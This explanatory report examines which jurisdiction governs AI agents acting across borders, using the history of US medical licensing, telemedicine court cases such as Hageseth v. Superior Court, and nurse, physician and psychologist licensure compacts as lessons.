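# Which jurisdiction governs an AI agent acting across borders: lessons from medical licensing and telemedicine

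## What it means for a jurisdiction to govern a service or an AI agent

Jurisdiction is a government's legal authority over people, property and conduct. It mostly depends on territory, so the simplest case is a doctor, a patient and a medical board all in the same state. Services delivered at a distance can involve more than one jurisdiction, and AI agents can involve even more. An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions for someone, such as ordering, booking or prescribing. Those actions can take effect in places where neither the provider nor the user has ever been.

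Suppose a company in Texas offers a health agent to the public and runs it on servers in Canada. A California resident on holiday in Germany tells the agent that she has lost her blood-pressure tablets. The agent picks a replacement, orders it from an online pharmacy and pays from her bank account at home. The dose is wrong, and she falls ill in Munich. Texas, Canada, California and Germany all have some tie to these events. Companies that offer agents face this problem constantly. Nannini and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that such providers "overwhelmingly" do not serve a single jurisdiction, and give legal advice as an extreme example, since restrictions on who may practise law vary across all 51 American jurisdictions.

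### Rules, regulators, courts and enforcement

Asking which jurisdiction governs an AI agent can mean asking whose rules apply to it, which regulator supervises it, which court hears disputes about it, or who can make the company obey. Each of these questions can have a different answer.

Whose rules apply depends on the power to make rules, which lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe. The usual American reference is the *Restatement (Fourth)*, the American Law Institute's summary of foreign relations law. Its basic test is whether a state has a "genuine connection" to what it wants to regulate, as *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) explains. Such a connection is easy to find. The American Society of International Law's guide for judges, *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), lists five accepted grounds, including conduct on the state's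 territory, the nationality of the person acting and the nationality of the victim. Conduct abroad with a substantial effect at home also counts.

Germany and the United States can therefore both claim the Munich case, and neither claim has priority under international law. The 1987 *Restatement* called on courts to weigh the competing interests and hold back where regulation was unreasonable. The current *Restatement* finds too little state practice to call that a rule of customary international law. Ryngaert agrees on that point but would like the principle to survive on another basis. The limits are tighter inside a federation. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), writing in the American Bar Association's magazine *GPSolo*, notes that the US Constitution restricts states from regulating in ways that harm interstate commerce, and that EU law likewise limits what its member states may legislate.

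Knowing which rules apply is not enough to identify the supervisor. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered, and systems whose output people use in the EU. A customer's flight to Munich might be enough to bring the Texan company under the Act. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that national market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and that agents make it harder to tell which of them should deal with a given problem.

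A court first decides whether it may hear a case, then whose law governs, which may be foreign law. In the EU, different regulations cover the two steps. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) cites Brussels I Recast for the choice of court and Rome I for the choice of law. In the United States, a defendant from elsewhere must have "minimum contacts" with the state where the court sits, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1945. According to Baker McKenzie, many California privacy laws bind companies in other states, but California's courts can hear a case against such a company only if it has deliberately targeted Californians. A passive website or a nationwide advertisement is not enough.

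A state's power to enforce rules is far narrower than its power to make them, and mostly stops at its border. According to the American Society of International Law's guide, American authorities may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if the court had power over the parties and the United States had the right to make the rule. Police also may not investigate or arrest anyone in another country without that country's consent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes acknowledged this limit in 1911, when he wrote that a state may punish someone who acts outside it and causes harm inside it, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

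Foreign courts can help enforce only some remedies. California enforces foreign money judgments under a statute that does not cover injunctions. A patient who won damages in Germany could therefore try to collect from a company with assets in California, but a German order to stop offering the agent could not be enforced under that statute. Such an order is often the remedy that matters to a safety regulator. American states can enforce one another's judgments more easily because the Constitution requires each state to give them "full faith and credit".

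Companies typically focus their compliance effort on places that they target or where they have assets or many customers. According to Baker McKenzie, they may feel "relatively safe" about the rest. A law that validly applies to a distant provider may therefore have very little effect on how that provider behaves.

### Connecting factors

A connecting factor is the fact that ties a case to one jurisdiction's law. Legislators and courts have six obvious candidates for the Munich case, and almost every other question depends on which one they choose.

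| Connecting factor | Law that would govern the Munich case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User's location | Germany's, until she crosses the next border | The company has to know where she is |
| User's residence | California's, wherever she travels | German authorities have no say over an injury in Munich |
| Provider's establishment | Texas's | Her protection depends on a state she may never have visited |
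| Server location | Canada's | The company can move the work to other servers |
| Place of effect | Germany's for the illness, perhaps California's for the payment | One action can have effects in several places |
| Contract choice | Whichever law the company wrote into its terms, probably Texas's | Some consumer law applies whatever the contract provides |

Existing laws use different ties, and California alone uses at least three of them in different statutes, as Baker McKenzie's examples show. Its wiretap law depends on whether someone sends or receives a communication in the state, or the communication passes through it. Its law on tracking devices reaches only a "person or entity in this state". Its online privacy law covers website operators anywhere in the world that collect personal information about people living in California. A single statute can also combine ties. The California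 Consumer Privacy Act protects residents, but its exception for business done wholly outside the state depends partly on where the consumer was when the company collected the data. Different rules might therefore apply to what the agent learned about the woman while she was at home and what it learned while she was in Munich.

Courts in most countries respect a contract's choice of governing law, with exceptions for laws that the parties cannot waive, such as consumer protection, privacy, competition and criminal law. Those laws cover much of what matters when an agent harms a member of the public. When a contract does not specify a governing law, the position is even less settled. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the intergovernmental body for cross-border private disputes, reviewed the subject in *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026).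 Its secretariat listed the location of the parties and the choice of connecting factors among the open questions for automated contracts, and proposed to keep monitoring them.

### What a licence does

Medicine has approached the same problem through professional licences, which in the United States each state issues separately. According to *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), applicants need a medical degree, at least one year of postgraduate training and a pass in one of two national examinations, and their physical, mental and moral fitness is also checked. Physicians renew the licence every year or two. It covers the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", so boards do not license dermatologists and surgeons separately. Pressure to become certified in a specialty comes largely from hospitals, when they decide which physicians may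 practise there.

A medical board can also discipline physicians after licensing them. According to the FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*, a board can investigate a complaint, hold a hearing, and then impose a fine or probation, withdraw the right to prescribe, or suspend or revoke the licence. A patient's malpractice claim is a separate proceeding and often ends in a settlement that an insurer negotiates without any finding of fault.

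A licence gives a regulator power it would otherwise lack over a distant physician, because the board can revoke the licence without seizing property or sending anyone across a border. A board has no licence to revoke if the practitioner never applied for one. Revocation ends the right to practise only in the state or territory that revoked the licence. The FSMB runs an alert service that tells other boards within 24 hours when one of their licensees has been disciplined elsewhere, and each board then decides whether to open its own case.

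Medicine has long experience with these questions. State legislatures set up medical boards in the late nineteenth century, and the FSMB's *Who We Are* dates the federation of those boards to 1912. Every board relies on a national examination, but each has kept its own authority over the people who pass it. American states and the European Union have chosen opposite connecting factors for remote care. American states came to treat it as practised where the patient is (the patient-location rule), while the European Union put telemedicine under the law of the place where the provider is established (the country-of-origin rule).

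### Who answers for an agent

A physician's licence attaches to a person, but an AI agent has no legal personality, so whichever jurisdiction governs, the party that has to obey is a human being or an organisation. California wrote part of this into statute in 2025. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

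Under this bar, defendants can still bring evidence on causation, on whether they could have foreseen the harm, and on the fault of others, and the plaintiff still has to prove the case. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that they knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy argument. They cited Air Canada, which told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02. Two business groups opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the committee's staff answered that it blocked only the autonomy argument. The section contains nothing about territory, so it would help the woman in Munich only if a court first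 decided that California law governs her claim.

Other authorities take the same approach. According to the HCCH's summary, the United Nations' model law on automated contracting attributes the actions of automated systems to people or companies. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, issued in final form in July 2026, starts from the premise that AI systems cannot themselves be liable, the law firm Freshfields reports. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) records that when California went to court in November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, the named defendant was the OpenAI Foundation.

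Even when people agree that someone must answer for an agent's actions, they still have to decide who. The Texan company may be only the deployer, the business that offers the agent, using a model from a developer in another state or country. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes a responsible party who both knows the risks and controls them, but that with agents, different parties have the knowledge and the control. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while the deployer adapts it to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill. Blycha and colleagues write that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and was authorised to act, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it.

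The answer affects which jurisdiction governs as well as who is liable. Under English law, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input, according to Out-Law News's report on the taskforce's statement, *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. If a regulator took the same view of who the provider is, a rule based on the provider's establishment could place the system under the developer's home jurisdiction instead of Texas.

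### Four questions for judging a rule

A legislature that has to choose a connecting factor for agents can test each candidate with four questions.

The people involved may not be able to know, at the time, the fact that decides which jurisdiction applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that an AI system could work out the applicable jurisdiction from real-time geolocation, information about the user or deployer, and the terms of any agreement. In the Munich case those sources conflict, because her phone is in Germany, her account has a Californian address and the contract probably names Texas. A rule based on the place of effect is even harder to apply, because the company would need to know at the time of the order where she will take the tablets.

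To enforce its rules, the responsible authority needs a person or company it can act against. Texas can act against the company because the company is there. A German authority can do so if the company has staff, assets or a revocable licence in Germany, or if a court elsewhere will help.

One test of a rule is whether it protects the person affected, who may not be the user. Reed and colleagues use the word "recipient" for anyone who experiences an AI system's action without having helped produce it. Recipients usually haven't accepted terms of service or chosen a provider. A rule can be easy to apply and enforce and still leave them with nowhere useful to complain.

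Two countries' laws can often apply to the same company without causing a problem. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurers that were already subject to British regulation, because it saw no conflict between the two sets of rules. It is harder to decide which law should govern when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. The traditional remedy is to weigh each state's interests case by case, which the same court called "too complex to prove workable" in 2004. The court was referring to judges, who decide after the event and with argument from both sides, whereas a company that runs an agent has to build its answer into the software before the agent places an order.

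## How the patient's location became the test in American medicine, 1889 to 2007

Most early American medical licensing laws were weak. Judge Hardiman (2026) recounted their history in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, while upholding New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state telemedicine doctors hold its licence. New York and New Jersey passed licensing laws as colonies, and by the 1830s nearly every state had one. Some laws only stopped unlicensed practitioners from suing over unpaid bills, which practitioners could avoid by charging in advance. Other states threatened fines or prison but rarely imposed them.

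Most legislatures then repealed these laws in the Jacksonian era, the decades of egalitarian politics around Andrew Jackson's presidency. Hardiman suggests they probably did so because medicine of the period often harmed people, many Americans thought of healing as closer to religion than to science, and most could not afford a physician. Licensing came back as medicine improved. The first new laws were passed by 1859, 35 states had licensing laws by 1890, and every state did by 1898.

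The Supreme Court approved the revival in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Frank Dent had practised in West Virginia since 1876. A later state law required physicians to hold a diploma from a reputable medical college, to have practised in the state for ten years, or to pass an examination. The state board rejected Dent's diploma, but he kept treating patients, and a court convicted and fined him. The Court unanimously upheld the conviction, holding that a state could protect its people from incompetent doctors as long as its requirements suited the profession and applicants could meet them with reasonable study.

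*Dent* is still a standard citation for state power over medicine. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) cited it in a report to Congress around 2010 to support the point that states may regulate what affects the health and safety of citizens "within their borders". That limit raised no difficulty in 1889, because Dent, his patients and the board were all in West Virginia. The Court held that a state may license doctors, but it did not decide where medicine takes place when the doctor and patient are in different states.

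### Courts that looked to the doctor's location

One answer was that treatment happens where the doctor is. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, came close to adopting it in *Wright v. Yackley* (1972). According to the opinion, a South Dakota doctor had treated a woman who lived there and given her prescriptions with unlimited refills. After she moved to Idaho, he supplied copies of the original prescriptions because she wanted to keep taking the drugs. She sued him in Idaho, alleging that the drugs had injured her. The trial court dismissed the case because it had no power over the doctor, and the Ninth Circuit agreed.

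The judges reasoned that a doctor, unlike a manufacturer sending goods into a market, responds to a particular person's need, so they should look to the place where the doctor meets that need. If the place of injury counted instead, malpractice would become a "portable tort", and a patient could sue in any state she chose to visit. The court also doubted that Idaho would gain from such a rule. It thought Idaho's main interest was that its people could get medical care wherever they went, and that doctors who feared lawsuits in distant states might be less willing to treat them.

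Other courts agreed. In *Cook v. GD Searle & Co., Inc* (1979), a federal court in Iowa listed *Wright* with three similar cases in which a patient received treatment in one state, suffered the harm in another and could not sue in the second state. The California Court of Appeal followed the same reasoning in *Prince v. Urban* (1996). Doctors in Illinois had prescribed drugs that left a patient in California so confused that she needed treatment at a detoxification facility. The judges called the case "close", but decided that the doctors had directed their services at a patient and not at California.

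Courts soon limited *Wright*. In *McGee v. Riekhof* (1978), a federal court in Montana distinguished it, noting that the South Dakota doctor in *Wright* had only copied an old prescription. New advice sent across a state line might have led to a different result. In 1984 the Ninth Circuit itself allowed Californians to sue a hospital just over the border in Arizona. The hospital drew more than a quarter of its patients from California and advertised in telephone listings there.

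The most recent case in this line resembles the one a health agent would raise. Susan Cox lived in Washington state, less than 20 miles from her doctor's town in Idaho. For six years the doctor prescribed her opioids and other drugs, and sent the prescriptions to Washington pharmacies when she asked. Cox died in 2022, allegedly of an overdose. In *Cox v. Gritman Medical Center*, Judge Forrest (2026) held that her family could sue in Washington. The practice served patients on both sides of the border, and the doctor had always known where Cox lived and had repeatedly sent prescriptions into Washington in compliance with its law. Forrest added that *Wright* "remains good law" for doctors whose cross-border prescriptions are isolated. A clinic that wanted to avoid Washington's courts could require its patients to collect their drugs in Idaho.

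These decisions all concern which court may hear a lawsuit. They do not determine whose licence the doctor needs, or even whose law decides the lawsuit. Forrest wrote that Idaho's law "may well govern" the Cox family's claim, although a court in Washington will hear it. State legislatures were therefore free to choose a different test for licensing, and they chose one in the 1990s.

### The model act of 1996

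South Dakota, home of the doctor in *Wright*, was among the first states to pass a law on remote care. Its law of March 1995 provided that a physician outside the state who diagnoses or treats a person inside it by electronic means is practising medicine in South Dakota. Florida, Texas and Oklahoma passed laws on remote care in the same year. In 1996 Utah adopted a definition of practising medicine that covers treatment by someone "in Utah or outside the state upon or for any human within the state".

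The FSMB tried to give the states a common text with its *Model Act to Regulate the Practice of Medicine Across State Lines* (1996). Under the act, a physician outside a state would be practising medicine there if they used data sent out of the state, electronically or otherwise, to treat a patient in the state or to give a documented opinion on that patient's diagnosis or treatment. A radiologist's report on a scan sent from another state would count as such an opinion, even if the radiologist never spoke to the patient.

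The FSMB did not want every such physician to apply for a full licence, so its model act offered a special-purpose licence that covered only remote practice. A physician with a full licence in one state could obtain this licence in another, and would accept the authority of the second state's board in return. The act exempted emergencies, infrequent practice and unpaid informal consultations between colleagues.

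The FSMB's scheme made compliance easier but left the patient's state with its power over the doctor. A physician with patients in twenty states would still need twenty licences, though shorter ones. HRSA's report describes more radical alternatives: registration, in which a doctor merely notifies the second state and submits to its discipline; mutual recognition, which nurses adopted through a compact in 2000; and a single federal licence. California's medical board had statutory authority to set up a registration scheme, but never did.

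Few legislatures took up the special-purpose licence. CLEAR's *Legislation Affecting Telemedicine Licensure (1995-1997)*, a survey from an association of professional regulators, covers 22 states. Only Alabama and Tennessee had created a special licence for telemedicine. Many of the others required a full licence and then wrote their own exceptions:

| State | Remote care allowed without a full licence |
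|---|---|
| Arizona | "Single or infrequent" consultations |
| Colorado | An "occasional case", with no regular office or hospital connection in the state |
| Illinois | Consultations, second opinions and follow-up care |
| Kansas | Physicians from bordering states, if they open no office and take no calls in Kansas |
| Mississippi | Cases in which a Mississippi doctor who already knows the patient asks for help |

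The rules that Turner and Mills drafted for Alabama's licensing commission further limited the special licence to physicians from states that offered something similar to Alabama's own doctors. Because so few states took part, this condition would have excluded physicians from most of the country. By the FSMB's count, 16 states had some form of limited licence around 2010. The federation's *Telemedicine Policies* (2020) reported that 12 boards issued one, while 49 state boards required telemedicine physicians to be licensed in the patient's state. Alabama abolished its special licence in 2022.

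The states accepted the FSMB's answer about where remote care takes place but mostly ignored its attempt to make that answer less burdensome. Some also addressed the problem in *Wright*. Oklahoma treated doctors who regularly provided remote care to its residents as having submitted to its courts, and North Carolina let its residents sue such doctors for malpractice in the state's own courts.

### Hageseth v. Superior Court

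A definition of practice has little effect on a doctor who ignores it and has no local licence to lose. California tested the remaining option, criminal prosecution, after a student died.

In June 2005 John McKay, a 19-year-old who had just finished his first year at Stanford, ordered 90 capsules of fluoxetine, the generic form of the antidepressant Prozac, from a website outside the United States. According to a legal column on FindLaw, the site advertised drugs "without the embarrassment of talking to a doctor". In a questionnaire, McKay gave an address in Menlo Park, California, reported moderate depression and attention problems, and stated that he was not suicidal.

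The website forwarded the order to JRB Health Solutions, a Florida company with a server in Texas. JRB passed it to a subcontractor, Christian Hageseth, a physician in Fort Collins, Colorado. Hageseth read the answers and issued a prescription without speaking to McKay. A pharmacy in Mississippi filled the prescription, and the capsules arrived in California by mail. Several weeks later McKay killed himself with car exhaust fumes. He had been drinking, and his blood contained a detectable amount of fluoxetine.

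Colorado had already restricted Hageseth's licence, to "research and independent medical exams only" according to California's investigators. In a later federal lawsuit, he said that he had believed he could still renew existing prescriptions online, and that McKay had reported an earlier prescription for Prozac (American Medical News, 2006). But according to the California court's summary, the questionnaire stated that McKay had never taken the drug. Hageseth gave up his Colorado licence in August 2005. California's prosecutors considered all of this "immaterial", since even an unrestricted Colorado licence would not have allowed him to practise in California.

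In May 2006 the district attorney of San Mateo County charged Hageseth with practising medicine without a licence, a felony, and a judge set bail at $500,000. Hageseth asked the courts to dismiss the case because he had never been in California at any relevant time and had no agent there. He argued that his practice of medicine "began and ended with the writing of the prescription in Colorado", that the pharmacy's work in Mississippi was a separate act under a separate licence, and that he had never communicated with McKay.

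Presiding Justice Kline, writing for a unanimous panel of the California Court of Appeal in *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), rejected the argument. He relied on an 1872 state law that courts had hardly ever used. It covers a crime that someone begins outside California and "consummates" inside it, through an agent or any other means proceeding directly from that person. Hageseth took this to mean that he or an agent had to be in California at some point before the crime was complete. Kline read the law as a version of Justice Holmes's 1911 principle, which does not require the offender to have been in the state.

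That reading required Kline to identify the harm. He identified it as the treatment of Californians by people who had not submitted to California's system of regulation, which the licensing law was meant to prevent. This harm was complete once an unlicensed doctor prescribed for someone in the state, so prosecutors did not have to prove that fluoxetine contributed to McKay's suicide. It was enough that Hageseth knew McKay lived in California and knew that the drug would go there. The intermediaries in Florida, Texas and Mississippi made no difference.

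*Wright* and the civil cases did not help Hageseth either. Kline wrote that the "minimum contacts" test they apply has "no place" in deciding whether a state may prosecute an individual, because a civil court can enter judgment by default but a criminal court cannot convict someone in their absence.

Hageseth also argued that the internet called for different treatment because doctors would not know they were breaking the law, and prosecution would not deter them but would discourage useful telemedicine. Kline dismissed the claim of ignorance, since any doctor knows that prescribing is medical practice and that states require licences for it. He took the argument about deterrence more seriously, because online prescribers often concealed their names and locations, and finding them was slow and expensive. But authorities sometimes found them, and refusing jurisdiction would give such doctors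 more freedom. As for telemedicine, he noted that California already let doctors elsewhere consult with a Californian colleague who kept authority over the patient's care.

The state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision in July 2007. Hageseth pleaded no contest in February 2009 and faced up to a year in jail, UPI (2009) reported. He served his sentence in Colorado and had to repay the Medical Board of California $4,000 for its investigation, according to American Medical News (2009). McKay's parents sued Hageseth, the pharmacy and the Florida firm for wrongful death. Pharmacy Times (2008) did not list the website among the defendants.

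The case is a narrower precedent than its reputation suggests. The ruling came from an intermediate court and binds only trial courts in California. It decided only whether the prosecution could go ahead, and because of the plea no jury examined the evidence. The facts also strongly favoured the state, since the doctor's licence was restricted, he had no conversation with the patient, and the patient died. Even so, the case showed that the patient-location rule could reach a doctor who had never been in the patient's state, at least when he lived where American law enforcement could find him.

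### Reasons for the rule

The FSMB's template for state legislation, *A Guide to the Essentials of a Modern Medical Practice Act*, places medical practice where the patient is so that "the full resources of the state" are available to protect that patient. An injured patient is in that state, usually along with the hospital that treats the injury and often the pharmacy that supplied the drug. The state's officials are likely to hear of the problem first.

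The location of witnesses and evidence is a fairly weak reason to favor the patient's state. Susan Cox took her drugs, overdosed and died near her home, and her husband had watched her become confused and start to fall. But the doctor made the prescribing decisions in Idaho. Forrest found the evidence was spread over both states, and observed that its location matters less now that communication and travel are easy.

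Political accountability is a stronger argument for the patient-location rule. A patient in California can vote for the legislators who write California's medical practice act and can complain to them if the board is lax. A board in Colorado answers to people in Colorado and has less reason to spend its budget on a complaint from elsewhere. If the doctor's state governed, physicians who wanted lenient supervision could also settle in whichever state offered it and treat patients everywhere from there. Under that rule, all doctors who treat people in California must meet the same standard.

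Protection against harm favours using the patient's location at the time as the connecting factor, while accountability favours the place where the patient lives and votes. McKay was a California resident at his California address, so Kline could use "resident" throughout his opinion without choosing between the two. Utah's law refers to "any human within the state" and so depends on presence alone, which has become the general rule. *Professional Requirements*, a guide from the Center for Connected Health Policy, describes telehealth as taking place at "the physical location of the patient".

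### What the rule costs

The most visible drawback is the number of licences physicians need. Parker (2026), in *State Medical Licenses Without Borders*, objects that physicians must repeat a substantially similar process in every state where they have a patient, unless an exception applies. About 15 per cent of Americans live in rural areas but only about 10 per cent of physicians practise there, and telemedicine could give rural patients access to more doctors. The repetition is hard to defend on grounds of quality, because HRSA found that the basic standards for physicians had become largely uniform and that most of the differences were in paperwork. It suggested that boards could better spend the money on disciplining bad doctors. Parker wants Congress to make states recognise one another's medical licences much as they recognise driving licences.

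Patients who travel are a harder problem because their location, which determines the law that applies, can change between appointments. Suppose a woman from Ohio has seen the same doctor for ten years and calls him while visiting her daughter in another state. He knows her case as well as he did before and would give the same advice. Under a strict patient-location rule, however, he is now practising in the other state and needs its licence unless one of its exceptions covers the call. An exception for follow-up care like the one Illinois adopted would probably cover it, but one limited to consultations between doctors would not. He also has to find out where she is every time she calls, since he can't tell from her phone number.

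A Californian might fall ill in another state and see a doctor there, who writes her a prescription knowing that she is about to go home. Kline called this a "common situation" and stated in a footnote that his opinion did not address it. Treating that doctor like Hageseth would make it risky for doctors to treat any visitor. But the distinction between the two cases depends on where the patient was when the doctor saw her, so it does not help when they have met only online.

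The licensing rule and the civil cases conflict when a patient moves permanently. If the doctor in *Wright* sent the same copies today, an Idaho court would still have no power to hear his former patient's malpractice claim. But he would be prescribing without an Idaho licence for someone he knew to be in Idaho, and the state could prosecute him if it followed *Hageseth* and none of its exceptions applied. He would be safest refusing the refill, which could leave her without her medicine until she found a new doctor.

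## Licensure compacts, 2000 to 2026

Licensure compacts were a later attempt to spare professionals repeated applications. Each is an agreement that several states have enacted as law to speed up or share licensing. The nurses' compact began operating in 2000, the doctors' in 2017 and the psychologists' in 2020. All three let the patient's state regulate how a professional treats people there, but they differ over who decides whether the professional may practice there.

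### One licence for nurses

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), an association of regulators, began work on the first compact in 1996. Its task force wanted "a state nursing license recognized nationally and enforced locally", according to the history in the *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report*. That report comes from the Interstate Commission of Nurse Licensure Compact Administrators (ICNLCA), the member states' joint agency for running the compact. Eight states, including Texas, Utah and North Carolina, started the compact in 2000.

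A nurse applies to the board of the state where she legally lives. If she meets the compact's standards, that board gives her a multistate licence, which lets her work in every other member state, in person or remotely, without applying to that state's board. If she moves permanently to another member state, she has 60 days to apply for a licence there, under a rule adopted in 2024.

A nurse who lives in Texas can telephone a patient in Utah without a Utah licence, but she must follow Utah's nursing law during the call. A bill that the Michigan Legislature (2025) considered lists the compact's purposes, which include giving every member state "the authority to hold a nurse accountable" under state practice laws. Utah's board can therefore withdraw her right to practise in Utah. Only the Texas board can act against the licence itself, and if it revokes the licence, she loses the right to practise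 in every member state.

This arrangement uses two connecting factors. The nurse's residence determines which state licenses her, and the patient's location determines which state's rules she follows at work. Utah has to trust Texas's judgement about who is fit to be a nurse, and the original compact gave it little assurance that the two states checked the same things.

By 2013 few new states were joining the Nurse Licensure Compact, because it did not require criminal background checks. A state that checked its own nurses would have had to admit nurses from states that did not. NCSBN redrafted the whole compact to include uniform licensing requirements, among them federal and state background checks, and its members approved the new version in 2015. The new compact took effect in July 2017, when North Carolina became the 26th state to enact it, and began operating in January 2018.

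The new version attracted more members, and 43 states and territories had joined by September 2025. States were more willing to accept one another's licences once they had agreed on minimum requirements for a licence.

### Separate licences for doctors

Doctors chose a more cautious design, the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which sped up the process of getting ordinary state licences but did not create a national or multistate one. The FSMB completed the compact in 2014, and Colorado issued the first licence under it to a Wisconsin physician on 20 April 2017, according to O'Reilly's explainer for the American Medical Association, *What's the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact?*

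Section 1 of the *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission [IMLCC], 2015) makes the patient's location the connecting factor: "the practice of medicine occurs where the patient is located" when the doctor treats them. A doctor must therefore be under the authority of the medical board in the patient's state, and each board gains that authority by issuing its own full licence.

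The process begins with a doctor choosing a state of principal license. She must already be fully licensed there, and she must either live there, do at least a quarter of her medical work there, or have an employer there. If no member state meets any of those last three conditions, she can use the state where she pays federal income tax as a resident. That state's board verifies her education and examination results, takes her fingerprints for a criminal background check, and issues a letter of qualification if she is eligible.

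She then selects the other states where she wants to practise and pays their fees. Their boards must issue licences without verifying her education and examinations again. After that, they treat her much like any other licensee, and she must renew each licence and meet each state's continuing-education requirements.

The compact's standards are higher than those for an ordinary licence. A doctor needs specialty certification, which state boards do not generally require, and must have passed each part of the national examination within three attempts. Any criminal conviction, past discipline by a licensing board or open investigation disqualifies her. Doctors who do not qualify can still apply to each state in the usual way. The boards therefore gave up the power to repeat one another's checks only for doctors whom few of them would have rejected.

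By August 2026 more than 65,000 doctors had joined the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact and boards had issued over 220,000 licences through it, according to IMLCC's *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026). Its members were 44 states, the District of Columbia and Guam, though four of these jurisdictions had not yet begun to take part. One was probably New Mexico, since the New Mexico Medical Board's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact (IMLC) Update* gave December 2026 or January 2027 as the expected launch date.

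It takes an average of 38 days to get the letter and another 22 for all the requested licences to arrive. In IMLCC (2025), a study of completed applications, the average wait for a letter rose from 36 days in 2019 to 52 in 2022 before falling again, while the wait for licences after that stayed between 18 and 21 days throughout. Some boards are much faster. North Carolina issued licences in less than ten days in the first five months of 2026, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *IMLC's impact on NC* (2026). Hunt (2026) told Maine's medical board in *2025 Annual Licensing Report* that an automated link to the commission has made initial licences there instantaneous.

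Cost is more of an obstacle. The letter costs $700, of which $400 goes to the commission and $300 to the state of principal license. Each state then charges its own licence fee. In August 2026 the commission told California's osteopathic board that a Californian licence would cost $650 if the state joined. A doctor who bought four licences at that price would pay $3,300, including the letter, before any renewals. Applicants get four licences on average, but 62 per cent get only one or two, and a small group raises the average by getting seven or more.

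The medical compact therefore does little to help the woman from Ohio who calls her doctor while visiting her daughter. He would have to apply for a licence in the daughter's state before she travelled, and few doctors will pay hundreds of dollars for a licence to treat one patient who is away on holiday. A nurse could take the same call if both states belonged to the nursing compact.

### Discipline across state lines

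Outside a compact, a board that learns one of its licensees has been disciplined elsewhere decides for itself whether to open a case. The medical compact makes some consequences of discipline automatic. Suppose a doctor has her principal licence in Ohio and has used the compact to get licences in Indiana, Kentucky and Michigan.

Each of the four boards must report public actions and complaints against her to the commission, and must share complaint or disciplinary information when another member board asks for it. The boards may also investigate her jointly. A subpoena from Indiana is enforceable in Kentucky, and Indiana's board can investigate a suspected breach of Kentucky's medical practice law.

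If Ohio revokes or suspends her licence, the other three licences automatically take the same status. If Ohio later reinstates her, she still has to ask Indiana, Kentucky and Michigan to do the same. If Indiana revokes her licence, the others are suspended for 90 days while their boards investigate, although any board can end its own suspension early. If Indiana imposes a lesser penalty, such as a fine, the other boards can either accept its findings as conclusive and impose the same penalty or a lighter one, or pursue a separate case.

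Under these rules, the state of principal license has no authority over how the doctor treats patients in Indiana, but it can end her practice there. She has some control over which board holds that power, because she can name a new state of principal license at any time if she has the required connection to it.

Few doctors have faced these rules. IMLCC's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact FY2025 Annual Report* counted 87 disciplined physicians between 2017 and mid-2025. By the end of July 2026 the total was 175 out of 65,558 participating doctors, or less than 0.3 per cent. The number disciplined had doubled in about a year while the number participating grew by roughly a third, perhaps because more doctors had held several licences for long enough to attract complaints. The low rate cannot show that the compact protects patients, because the compact admits only doctors without a disciplinary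 record.

Automatic discipline works best when member states agree on what counts as misconduct. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some states worried that a doctor punished in one member state could lose her licence in another where the same care was lawful. The commission reported in August 2026 that no physician had been disciplined for actions governed by another state's medical practice act, and that boards had opened no joint investigations into reproductive or gender-affirming care. This record is reassuring for the first few years, but the automatic provisions remain in the text, and a single revocation could test them.

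### A narrower permission for psychologists

The Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact (PSYPACT) permits psychologists to do particular kinds of work, rather than giving them a multistate licence or a set of new licences. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards drafted it, and psychologists began applying in 2020. By August 2025 it had 43 members, according to a table in ICNLCA's report.

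A psychologist with a licence in a member state can apply for two authorisations. One allows remote sessions with clients in any other member state. The other allows in-person work for up to 30 days a year in each member state, which might suit someone who needs to give evidence at a trial or keep seeing a client who has moved temporarily. A psychologist who wants to open a permanent office in another state still has to get that state's ordinary licence.

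A psychologist with licences in several member states must treat the one they are in during a remote session as their home state. The client's state sets the rules for the session and can withdraw the psychologist's authority to practise there. Any such restriction, in any member state, ends the psychologist's eligibility for remote practice throughout the compact. This rule is harsher than the medical compact's, which lets other boards lift a suspension after reviewing the facts. However, the psychologist keeps the home licence unless the home board decides otherwise.

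| | Nurses | Doctors | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the professional receives | One multistate licence | A full licence from each chosen state | Authorisation for remote or temporary work |
| Whose rules govern the care | The patient's state | The patient's state | The client's state, or the state visited |
| If the home state revokes the licence | The right to practise ends in all member states | All compact licences take the same status | The authorisation ends in all member states |
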